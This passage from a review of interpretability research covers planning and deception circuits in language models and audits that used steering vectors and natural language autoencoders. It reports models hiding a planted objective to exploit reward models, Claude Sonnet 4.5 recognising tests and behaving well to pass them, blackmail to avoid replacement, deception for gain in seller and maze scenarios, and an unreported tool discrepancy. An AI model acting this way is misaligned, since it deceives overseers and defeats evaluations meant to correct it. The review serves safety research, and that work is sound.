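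Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what a model represents at the line break with what it uses. In the largest Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models they tested, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. They replaced the activation there with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme up to 63 percent of the time in Gemma 3 27B but had almost no effect in any other model, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. An auditor who relied on the probe would have reported a plan in the Llama model, even though the model's output did not depend on it.

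Ma and Rui also traced some of the attention steps that the Haiku graph could not show because it held attention fixed. In Gemma 3 27B, five attention heads carried the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Patching any one of them had no measurable effect, but patching all five along this route changed the rhyme 57 percent of the time. Maar and colleagues studied the next step in Gemma 2 9B, where two heads read the rhyme while the model wrote the second line. Patching both reproduced between 59 and 93 percent of the steering effect in four couplets.

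Other models improvise on the task where Haiku planned. Nainani and Watts (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, found that Gemma 2 2B wrote the same poem by improvising and switched between planning and improvising on similar programming problems. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports a larger attempt to repeat the Haiku experiments on open models with open cross-layer transcoders. Across 8,640 lines, interventions at the line break almost completely determined the next word, but the effect faded before the end of the line and did not control the rhyme.

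In the same paper, steering again worked at just one position in each poem, but that position was the same for any direction the researchers added. Only the strength of the effect depended on the feature. If this is also true of Haiku, the fact that steering worked only at the line break is weaker evidence of planning than it seemed. The paper offers three possible explanations for the missing plans: the models may be too small, at a hundredth to a thousandth of Haiku's estimated size; their transcoders may lack the right features; or the models may really improvise. The Llama result suggests that size alone doesn't explain the missing plans.

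### A network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The network in these studies was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for good play without giving it a model of what each move does. It has three layers, runs them three times before each move, and carries their state from one move to the next. Each layer's state has 32 channels, each a grid of numbers that matches the board.

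In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could predict the network's actions about 50 steps ahead from its activations. They also noticed that the network sometimes moved in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more computation before it pushed a box.

Long-range prediction doesn't prove planning, for the reason Hanna and Ameisen gave. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They trained probes to read two things about each square from the network's representations: the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. These readings formed connected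 paths from boxes to targets. When an attractive route was blocked, the network replaced it with a longer one. Editing the representations made the network form and carry out different plans.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that individual channels already contained the plan, so they didn't need probes. If a box in row 1, column 1 must reach row 3, column 3 by moving down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is active at rows 1 and 2 of column 1, and a "right" channel is active at columns 1 and 2 of row 3. The channel active at a square shows which way the box will move from there.

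They inspected all 96 channels by hand. They then edited channels to make the player take a different action, and measured how often this worked over 10,000 moves.

| Channels | Number | What they represent | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Future path of a box | 86.3% |
| Player movement | 10 | Future path of the player | 53.2% |
| Combined paths | 29 | Several directions together | No separate score |
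| Next action | 8 | The player's next move | 98.9–99.7% |
| Objects | 8 | Positions of targets, boxes or the player | No score |
| Unlabeled | 21 | Unknown | No score |

The score for player movement is low partly because those channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. The researchers also erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier moves but let the network recompute them from the current board. The share of puzzles it solved fell by 57.6 percent. It fell by 10.5 percent when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3 percent when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels.

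### Extending and abandoning a path

The network builds its paths with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. Taufeeque and colleagues examined these weights and described the following process:

1. Some kernels detect boxes, targets and the player, and activate a few squares of path next to them.
2. Other kernels extend each path one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so the network tends to turn only when it can't continue.
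3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The extension kernels carry these back along the path, which erases the steps that led to a dead end and lets another route take over.
4. If two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

The researchers tested the last step on a level where going down and then right was as good as going right and then down. The network initially represented both routes and settled on one within two moves. When they ablated the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. They also multiplied the extension weights by 1.4, which made long paths more stable. The altered network solved a puzzle on a 40 × 40 board, though it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

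Another prediction concerned the network's preference for short routes. Training subtracted 0.1 points for every move, but the path channels don't represent this penalty. The network usually picks the shorter route because the two ends of that path meet first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

This explanation is more complete than the rhyme graph in that it describes weights the network uses on every board, while an attribution graph covers a single prompt. Taufeeque and colleagues also found the extension kernels and the competition between directions in four other networks trained from different random starting weights. They still call their work partial because they couldn't label 21 channels. The network's design also made their work easier, since each step of the plan has a place on a grid that matches the board. A language model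 has no such grid.

They also describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. Its search for a path supports this description. But its goal is visible on the board as a set of target squares, whereas an auditor would be looking for a goal that nobody had specified.

### From a rhyme to a long-term goal

In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break, whereas an agent on a long task may write thousands of tokens and read the results of its actions along the way. The rhyme can still be treated as a small version of long-term planning because, in both, an early representation of the end could influence the steps toward it. Lindsey and colleagues saw this structure in a setting closer to deception, where Haiku started with a target answer to a problem and worked backward to invent an intermediate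 value that would lead there, while appearing to reason forward.

The mechanisms, however, seem specific to each task. Maar and colleagues found that the heads that carry rhymes contribute little when a model plans the answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with the kinds of planning that are common in training. An auditor therefore couldn't use the rhyme circuit to look for a plan to fail an evaluation. The content of such a plan is also harder to represent. Haiku has a feature for "rabbit", but is unlikely to have one for "do badly on the chemistry questions so that the developers release me". Lindsey and colleagues suspect that complex plans require combinations of features, but don't know how these would work.

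The nearest evidence of a lasting goal comes from a model trained to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short dialogues they tested, whatever the subject. Without the dialogue format, the same questions activated it only once. The model often followed a requested poem with an extra verse about the poem itself. When the researchers suppressed the bias features, the probability of it starting such a verse fell from about 48 to 12 percent, and the share of answers about law schools that ended with advice to call 911 fell from 42 to 6 percent. Training had never directly rewarded either behavior, so a shared goal is a better explanation than two separate habits.

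The same model also recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, which training had rewarded directly. The bias features contributed to this answer, but other routes, including features for ordinary herbs, contributed more. Someone reading the transcripts would have seen three odd behaviors with no sign that one was mostly a habit, a distinction an auditor needs. But the researchers had built the goal into the model and knew what to look for, and each test covered a single reply.

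Showing that a model pursues a goal over a long task would take more. Researchers would need to find a representation of the goal that does more than repeat the instructions, and show that changing it redirects many later actions of different kinds. They would also need to block the model's usual route. A model that plans would then find another way to the same end, as the Sokoban network does at a dead end, while a model acting from habit would carry on as before or fail. A model can also write a plan in its notes and reread it later, so researchers could delete the notes to test whether the activations still represent the goal. The rhyme studies suggest further controls, such as adding random directions of equal strength and checking that the model uses the information a probe can read.

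Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing the graph for a long task backward from a direction that represents a whole action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion, because a long task has no single output token to start from. They note that few researchers have tried this. They saw little complex planning in Qwen-3, but they expect reinforcement learning to encourage more. In ordinary training on text, the correct next word follows even when the model guesses badly, whereas a model that learns from its own actions has to deal with the consequences of a bad choice, as the Sokoban network did.

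Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation, so for now, failing to find a plan should only slightly reduce an auditor's suspicion that a model is dangerous.

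## Withheld answers as a stand-in for deception

A language model can represent the right answer to a question and still give a wrong one while producing a single token. Some researchers study tasks like this because they resemble deception but are short enough for circuit analysis. In one, a model picks wrong answers for users who announce a harmful purpose. In another, the prompt forbids the correct word. In others, the prompt tells the model to lie. How much researchers can learn about deception from these tasks depends on whether a model that withholds an answer is doing the same thing as one that deceives.

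### Harm pressure in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report that Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option questions they gave it. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, an effect they call harm pressure. The base model, which hadn't yet been trained to act as an assistant, still answered every question correctly. The effect therefore appears only after that training, though parts of the mechanism may exist before it.

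On ordinary questions, Haiku works much as Chinchilla did, with certain attention heads carrying the right option's letter forward to the answer. To check whether the harmful statement changed which option Haiku treats as correct, the researchers looked at a feature that is normally active on correct answers. The feature was weaker when the harmful statement was present, but in 93 percent of the questions it was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one.

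The answer heads often attended to the wrong option, so the interference had to be in the attention step. If a later part of the model had switched the letter, the heads would still have attended mostly to the right option.

A head's attention score depends on how the features in its query combine with those in a key:

score = sum of qᵢ × kⱼ × wᵢⱼ over all pairs of features

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are the activations of a query feature and a key feature, and wᵢⱼ comes from the head's weights. In the answer heads, "an answer is needed" and "this is the correct answer" together raise the score. Under harm pressure, the query side has a feature that Goel and colleagues named "refuse and redirect", which is usually active when Haiku detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. It lowers the score when paired with key features for harmful content. In one typical answer head, this interaction was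 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The refusal feature had almost no direct interaction with the "correct answer" feature.

As an invented example, suppose the first pair adds 4 to the right option's score and 1 to the wrong option's. If the right option also seems more harmful, the second pair might subtract 4 from its score and only 1 from the other. Both options then score zero, so the head's scores no longer separate the right option from the wrong one.

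Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 percent, and making the wrong option seem more harmful raised it to 81 percent. Making the right option seem less harmful didn't reliably help, although we would expect it to under this account. Goel and colleagues think the assessment of harm may be spread over many features and layers. They also found that parts of the activations their features don't capture interact with the refusal feature, so the explanation is incomplete.

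The mechanism fits the accuracy of 48.1 percent well. A model trying to withhold the right answer could choose the other of the two options every time, but Haiku still answered 62 of the 129 questions correctly, about as many as expected by chance. This looks more like a refusal habit that disrupts the usual way of choosing than a plan to mislead. Goel and colleagues saw similar interactions when users listed symptoms and asked for a diagnosis, or wanted help with a fake invoice, but there Haiku openly declined and suggested a doctor or a legitimate template.

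### Reflex or strategy

The multiple-choice format may produce what looks like deception. Smith and colleagues examined an early version of another harm-pressure dataset, in which the user says that a correct answer would help build a weapon and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then said it was deliberately trying to frustrate the user's goal. A model trying to fool someone wouldn't volunteer this. Smith and colleagues think Gemma was probably trying to refuse in a format that didn't allow refusals, although it may also have tried to deceive and failed to hide it. A later version of the dataset is less heavy-handed, but *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) still reports errors in its labels.

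Smith and colleagues sort such cases with a three-level scale adapted from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively, through the shape of its body. An opossum that plays dead responds to a threat, but by instinct. Only the third example, a poker player who bluffs, is a strategic deceiver. The player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe, and would play differently against an opponent who could see the cards.

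A single observation is often not enough to tell the last two levels apart. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be misleading its owner, or may only have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly skeptical. If it keeps whining the same way, it is probably acting from habit. The equivalent test for Haiku would be to change what the user knows or can check and see whether its answers change.

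### A forbidden word in Llama 2

Following an instruction not to say a particular word is a less ambiguous task. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama 2 to answer truthfully in one word but never to use a forbidden word. For "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", they could forbid "California", the right answer, or an irrelevant word such as "Florida". Forbidding the right answer lowered its odds more than a thousandfold on average, and the model often gave a wrong answer instead.

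The smallest version of the model, with 7 billion parameters, has 1,057 components that write to the final position: 1,024 attention heads, 32 MLP blocks and the starting vector. To measure each one's direct effect, the researchers patched its output from a run in which the right answer was forbidden into one in which it wasn't, leaving every other output unchanged. They then calculated how far the log-odds of the right answer moved:

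log-odds = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability of that answer. Log-odds are convenient here because the effects of independent pieces of evidence add up.

Replacing the 35 most important components together suppressed the right answer as strongly as replacing all 1,057. The number was almost the same in larger versions of Llama 2 (36 with 13 billion parameters and 34 with 70 billion). Each component can be fairly weak, because if 35 of them contributed equally to a thousandfold reduction in the odds of the right answer, each would lower those odds by only about 18 percent.

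The components contributed unequally and worked in different ways. Twenty-eight of the 35 were attention heads, and the other seven were MLP blocks. The ten strongest heads gave the forbidden word an average of about 20 percent of their attention, compared with under 1 percent for the remaining heads. They also tended to lower the score of whatever they attended to. The top head gave the word 57 percent of its attention, but another head near the top gave it only 0.04 percent, while a head outside the circuit attended to the word more and suppressed it more strongly. Wang and colleagues couldn't fully explain what determines where even one suppressing head attends, and they left the MLP blocks for later work.

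One of the heads attended to "California" even when it wasn't the forbidden word, and the researchers used this to make the heads suppress an answer that was allowed. When they forbade "floor", which has nothing to do with the bridge, Llama 2 answered "California" with a probability of 96.3 percent. When they added "from California" to the description of the assistant at the start of the prompt, that fell to 17.7 percent and "San Francisco" became the top answer. Restoring the original output of the strongest suppressing head alone made "California" the top answer again, at 37.3 percent.

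### Whether a messy mechanism has a short description

Wang and colleagues took the variety of the heads and the success of this attack as signs that Llama 2 relies on messy heuristics. They raised the possibility that some behavior is computationally irreducible, meaning that no method of predicting it is much shorter than running the model. If so, no amount of effort would produce a full explanation of that behavior.

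A reader objected that the attack was evidence of understanding, because the researchers had used what they learned about what the heads attend to to find a prompt that breaks the model, and so had predicted its behavior from part of the mechanism. The researchers agreed that they understood it in that sense. But the attack worked on some prompts and failed on others, and they doubted that a rule covering every case would fit into a hundred pages. They had also found the word "California" by searching for the words that attracted the heads most, which takes less understanding than deducing it would.

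The objection seems right about the attack, because simple mechanisms have weaknesses too. "Suppress any place name that could be the answer" is a short rule, and a prompt could make it fail in much the same way. In the line-breaking study, inserting "@@" into ordinary prose made Haiku miscount, and this failure supported a fairly simple explanation.

The variety among the heads is better evidence of complexity, but it is also limited. The researchers put only moderate effort into explaining the heads, and they acknowledged that heads might be the wrong units. The attack worked on the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but they couldn't find one for the largest, which may have a cleaner mechanism or may just have been harder to experiment on. Llama 2's training data also probably contained few instructions of this kind. Another reader suggested that the heads serve some broader purpose,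 such as avoiding certain words while still making sense. If so, a description of what they do in this one game would look more complicated than a description of that purpose.

### Circuits for instructed lying

Several studies have looked for the parts of a model that matter when it obeys an instruction to lie. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model prompts such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" Chat models place a few fixed marker tokens between the question and the answer, and much of the computation for the lie took place at these tokens. When they converted the activations there into word predictions, candidate lies such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" appeared before the model had begun its answer.

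They then blocked parts of the computation to see which steps the lie needed:

1. Around layer 10, the markers collect information about the subject, here Australia.
2. Around layers 11 and 12, they collect the instruction to lie.
3. Around layer 13, the final position reads the combined result and the model goes on to produce the false answer.

Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 heads reduced false answers to about the rate at which the model makes honest mistakes. Switching off 20 also changed longer replies. Asked to lie about Jeff Bezos, the intact model described a line cook from New Orleans, while the altered one described the founder of Amazon. This is good evidence about where the instruction to lie takes effect, but it doesn't explain how the model chooses "Sydney" instead of "Melbourne".

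Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, followed a related change from layer to layer. They computed a direction for truth by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, separately for prompts that asked for honesty and prompts that asked for lies. The two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers where both could be measured. The lying direction turned away in the middle layers and pointed almost the opposite way by the late layers. Patching a few middle-layer heads from lying runs into honest ones changed both the answer and the direction. Yang and colleagues conclude that the changes in answer and direction have a common cause, but they don't claim that the rotation produces the lie.

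The same rotation appeared when the model had to report whether an object was to the left or right from another person's point of view, a task that involves no deception. The model works out one answer and then converts it into another, as it does when it lies on request. A deception detector based on the rotation would therefore also flag honest descriptions of what another person sees.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports an overlap between lying and agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion. Across twelve models, a median of 67 percent of the most important attention heads for such agreement were also among the most important for telling true statements from false ones. Silencing the shared heads in a model with 2 billion parameters raised its agreement with mistaken users from 28 to 81 percent, but hardly affected its accuracy when it judged statements without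 a user's opinion. The overlap with instructed lying was smaller in most of the seven models tested, ranging from 25 to 74 percent. Pandey uses "lying" for a signal that separates true from false assertions and makes no claim about intent, so the paper's "lying circuit" is closer to an error detector.

Feature labels can be just as hard to interpret. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) reports a cluster of ten "deception" features, the most central of which are "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality". Strengthening or suppressing those two together had a significantly larger effect than strengthening or suppressing pairs of the others. But a model that properly declines to reveal a password would presumably also need a confidentiality feature.

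### Deception that nobody asked for

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) tested four reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They put the models in five situations where deception is advantageous but did not instruct them to lie. In one, a car seller knows about defects that a buyer asks about. In another, a guide who is paid per instruction can prolong a walk through a maze. Because the researchers knew the defects and the maze, a program could label each answer without human judgment.

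Their method also deals with outputs longer than one token. They kept the first k sentences of a model's reasoning, had the model write 50 different continuations, and counted how many ended deceptively:

deception rate after sentence k = deceptive continuations / 50

Merrill and Srivastava call a rise of more than 0.3 in the rate of deceptive continuations a commitment point. For example, if 10 of 50 continuations are deceptive after one sentence and 30 of 50 after the next, the rate rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Commitment points came on average about 60 percent of the way through the reasoning, and they could then concentrate patching on those points. In each model, fewer than 10 percent of the attention heads, chosen in one situation, were enough to suppress deceptive commitments in the other situations too.

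This is closer than an instructed lie to the kind of deception that worries auditors, and the transfer between situations suggests that the heads do something fairly general. But only 16 to 58 percent of the deceptive traces, depending on the model, contained a commitment point. The labels also record what a model did but not why. In the maze, any recommended step that isn't on a shortest route counts as deceptive, so a guide that misreads the map gets the same label as one that misleads for a higher fee.

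### From a false answer to a deceptive one

Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, argue that finding more circuits won't by itself solve this problem. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Strategic deception is defined by beliefs and aims. A strategic deceiver acts on what it believes about its situation and about other minds, and would act differently if those beliefs changed. A model trained to call the sky green in every situation isn't one.
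2. Interpretability describes a model's algorithms.
3. To recognize deception in a circuit, researchers therefore need to know how beliefs and aims relate to the algorithm.
4. That relation may be simple, with one variable for each mental state, but nobody has shown that it always is.
5. So even a detailed account of a model's circuits might not be enough to build a reliable deception detector.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise. A belief might be made up of several simpler states, or a model might store it in several overlapping ways. In the hardest case, the state has no separate representation. A chess program that searches through possible moves can be said to know that one move is better than another, but this knowledge comes from the whole search, and no single stored value contains it. Angelou and Smith compare looking for such a value to asking where the university is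 after touring all the colleges and libraries at Oxford.

The forbidden-word study supports the view that deception requires more than a false output. Llama 2 gives a wrong answer, but it is following an openly stated instruction, and nobody need end up with a false belief about what it is doing. A complete circuit for this behavior would explain how the model suppresses an answer, but not how a model deceives. The study also shows that the algorithm can be untidy even when the behavior involves no beliefs about other people.

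Harm pressure gives a more mixed result. Haiku has one feature that roughly tracks which answer is correct and another that tracks an inclination to refuse. These are close to the simple correspondences that Angelou and Smith said researchers shouldn't count on. But the account explains the false answer without anything that represents what the user will believe after reading the wrong letter. This is a reason to doubt that the behavior is strategic, although an incomplete account can't rule it out.

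One reader of the argument suggested that if a model's belief in a fact has a clear representation, a detector could catch every case in which the model believes one thing and states another. These would include strategic lies, so auditors wouldn't need a theory of intentions. Smith replied that such representations may not exist even for simple facts, and cited the failure of *Fact Finding*. They seem even less likely for a belief such as "this safeguard is adequate". A model could also tell people what they want to hear without representing whether it is true. The detector would also miss the car seller misleading a buyer by leaving out a defect, since the seller need not state anything false.

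Another reader expected partial solutions to be valuable in practice. Smith accepted that the essay may have been overconfident, and that a probe trained on labeled examples might work even if no one understands how beliefs relate to algorithms. Cooney and colleagues likewise think a detector can help an audit even if it picks up something that only correlates with lying. They set a much higher standard for claiming, for example, 95 percent confidence that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. But using labels brings back part of the difficulty, because someone has to decide which training examples are deceptive.

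The argument doesn't rule out useful detectors, or circuits that explain parts of deception. Angelou and Smith themselves propose studying the abilities that deception requires one at a time, such as modeling what a user believes or recognizing a test. But researchers need behavioral evidence that a model is deceiving someone before they can use a circuit to explain how.

### Choosing a better target behavior

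A good target behavior should matter for safety, and researchers should be able to measure it cleanly, trigger it with a short prompt and know the truth about each example. The tasks studied so far meet these criteria to different degrees.

| Task | Safety relevance | Measurement | Triggering text | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm pressure | Moderate | One of two letters | A statement and a question | Answer known, motive unclear |
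| Forbidden word | Low | One word | A short instruction | Answer known, no deception |
| Instructed lying | Low to moderate | Often one word | A short instruction | Answer known, user asked for the lie |
| Deception for gain | High | 50 continuations per tested sentence | A scenario and dozens of sentences of reasoning | Facts known, mistakes may count as deception |

Safety relevance is the easiest to overestimate, because a task can share a name with a dangerous behavior but have little else in common with it. A good test is whether the explanation would change what an auditor does. Learning that harm pressure comes from a refusal habit would change it, because that suggests this kind of wrong answer isn't a sign of a hidden goal.

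Patching is easier when the behavior can be measured cleanly and a short text triggers it, because researchers have to score the output and write a closely matched prompt that doesn't trigger the behavior.

To establish ground truth, researchers need to know the correct answer, what the model believes, and whether its choice depends on what the listener believes. The model's belief is usually easy to check by asking the question in a neutral setting, though the prompt that triggers the behavior may change that belief. Cooney and colleagues point out that stricter checks are circular because demonstrating that a model holds a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore validate a detector only on lies that they can expose in some other way.

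Researchers could adapt the harm-pressure task to test whether the listener affects Haiku's answers. In one version, the user would say that an expert will check the answer immediately, and in the other, that nobody can check it. If Haiku's answers stayed the same, that would be evidence for a reflex. If it gave wrong answers mainly when they would go unnoticed, patching between the two versions could locate the parts of the model that respond to what the user can find out. Researchers would still have to rule out that Haiku treated one of the versions as a test or as fiction.

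## Audits that worked without a full mechanism

Auditors of commercial models usually start from an odd transcript and a vague guess about its cause, or from a test result that looks too good, and rarely from a behavior as well defined as choosing a name. So far they have mostly used steering vectors, probes and, since 2026, a tool that turns activations into readable text. None of these traces a computation from beginning to end, but auditors have found important things with them.

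### A model with a planted objective

It's hard to tell whether an audit has succeeded unless someone already knows what is wrong with the model. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective, and other researchers tried to find it without knowing what it was. The model was the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that recommended chocolate in soup. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in it for the biases of reward models.

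*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model came to behave this way. Its training text included made-up documents about a research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Later training taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 and to conceal this. An auditor who notices the preference for chocolate has found a symptom but not its cause, which is that the model has learned that reward models make these errors and exploits them.

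Bricken and colleagues later gave the task to AI agents. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained without the Oxford documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the first autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating text. An auditor outside the company often can't see the training data, and if a goal emerged without any document describing it, there would be no such text to find.

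### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognized

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them, so the tests were measuring its evaluation awareness.

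Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a steering vector to suppress Sonnet's evaluation awareness. They computed the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model took the tests. The rate of misaligned behavior rose to roughly 8 percent. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple vector. The team got this result with a very incomplete understanding of Sonnet's internals.

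When researchers used a vector to steer Sonnet toward thinking it was in real use, it blackmailed more in a test where a model can use blackmail to avoid being replaced. Several other vectors stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests but did not make it blackmail anyone. Perhaps those vectors removed only the remarks and left Sonnet's belief that it was being tested in place. Or perhaps the first vector removed the belief but caused the blackmail through some other effect. Google DeepMind calls telling such cases apart a core difficulty of the method. Researchers also can't resolve this by picking whichever vector produces the most misbehavior, because the rate would then reflect their choice of vector.

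The 8 percent is therefore good reason to distrust the 0 percent, but it doesn't measure how often Sonnet misbehaves in real use. The true rate could be higher, because the steering only partly removed the awareness, or lower, if side effects of the vector caused some of the misbehavior.

### Turning activations into text

To use a steering vector, the auditors had to suspect evaluation awareness first. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, can suggest things that nobody thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model they want to study:

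1. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation vector in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it, in at most about 500 tokens.
2. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the vector.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close to the original. The reconstructor meanwhile trains on the verbalizer's descriptions.

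They score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the mean activation, and 1 is perfect. The NLAs in the study reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, and without preparation the verbalizer wrote nonsense. So the researchers first trained both copies on short texts in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a document. These guesses strongly affect the final descriptions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in which the initial guesses were entirely implausible. The finished NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well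 as a normal one, but 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that a description is true.

Ordinary NLAs also produce false claims. Given a text about a historical dynasty, one might mention a king who doesn't appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighboring tokens. They could check this only for claims about the input text. Auditors care about claims about what the model believes, and there is no comparable text to check those against.

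A more direct test is to edit a description and see whether the model's behavior changes to match. For the couplet about the carrot, the description at the line break suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and used the difference as a steering vector. About half the time, Opus then ended the line on "mouse" or "house".

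In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions increased the share of odd answers more than a random vector did. This is stronger evidence than the mouse experiment because the edit didn't contain the answer it produced. But the behavior was fragile and apparently couldn't be reproduced through Anthropic's public interface.

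### Finding the hidden objective again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried NLAs on the model with the planted objective. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the original game. It could talk to the model and, depending on the trial, read NLA descriptions, inspect sparse autoencoder features or search the training data. To succeed, it had to report that the model knew about the biases of reward models. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two of the researchers had adjusted until the grades matched their own on 22 reports.

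| Data the agent could search | Effect of NLA descriptions | Effect of autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the cause | No reliable improvement |
| Early training text only | No benefit, since searching worked well | No reliable improvement |
| All training data | More wins | No reliable improvement |

Agents with all the data did worse than those with only the early text. The agents with all the data seemed to assume that the problem came from later training and mostly searched the data from that stage. Agents with only the early text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

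In a typical successful audit without access to training data, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read the descriptions across the response. Some of these descriptions identified the behavior as a known bias of reward models. Neither the NLA nor the sparse autoencoder had trained on the Oxford documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already held some knowledge of them. This advantage is legitimate because auditors would build an NLA for a real model in the same way.

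The NLA mostly helped agents connect the odd behaviors they had found to a common cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of behaviors they found. Success also depended on which layer the activations came from. The output of an NLA for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while the output of one for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not what they had in common. The researchers knew where to look because Lindsey and colleagues had already found a reward-bias feature near the middle, but auditors of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know this.

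### What the descriptions revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic also used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. In one transcript, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the prompt mentioned vodka, the first plausible clue. When researchers replaced the vodka with champagne, the model still answered in Russian. It seemed to keep treating the user as a Russian speaker despite the English prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples in the data.

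In a case that looked more like deception, Opus had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. They mentioned deception only at the token where Opus gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph also supported the idea that Opus had calculated the answer beforehand and relied on it. In the graph, "ends in 91" features were active before the tool call and outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output.

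In the audit, the researchers also looked for evaluation awareness that Opus didn't put into words. They read the descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts. In 7 of those 10 evaluations, Opus never mentioned a test in its own text.

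No one can check directly whether Opus believed it was being evaluated, so the researchers changed things that should affect that belief. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic lowered the measured awareness or left it the same, though some differences were small enough to be chance. Adding a steering vector for evaluation awareness raised the measured awareness, and subtracting the vector lowered it. The steering result is less convincing because the verbalizer may just have described the added vector.

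On the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which Opus openly said it was in a test. The 50 tokens often missed the short passage where Opus said so, and the descriptions didn't mention it even at neighboring tokens. Reading every token would be impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, because each activation requires a description of about 500 tokens. An auditor with a long transcript therefore has to guess which parts to examine.

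### Monitors for reward hacking

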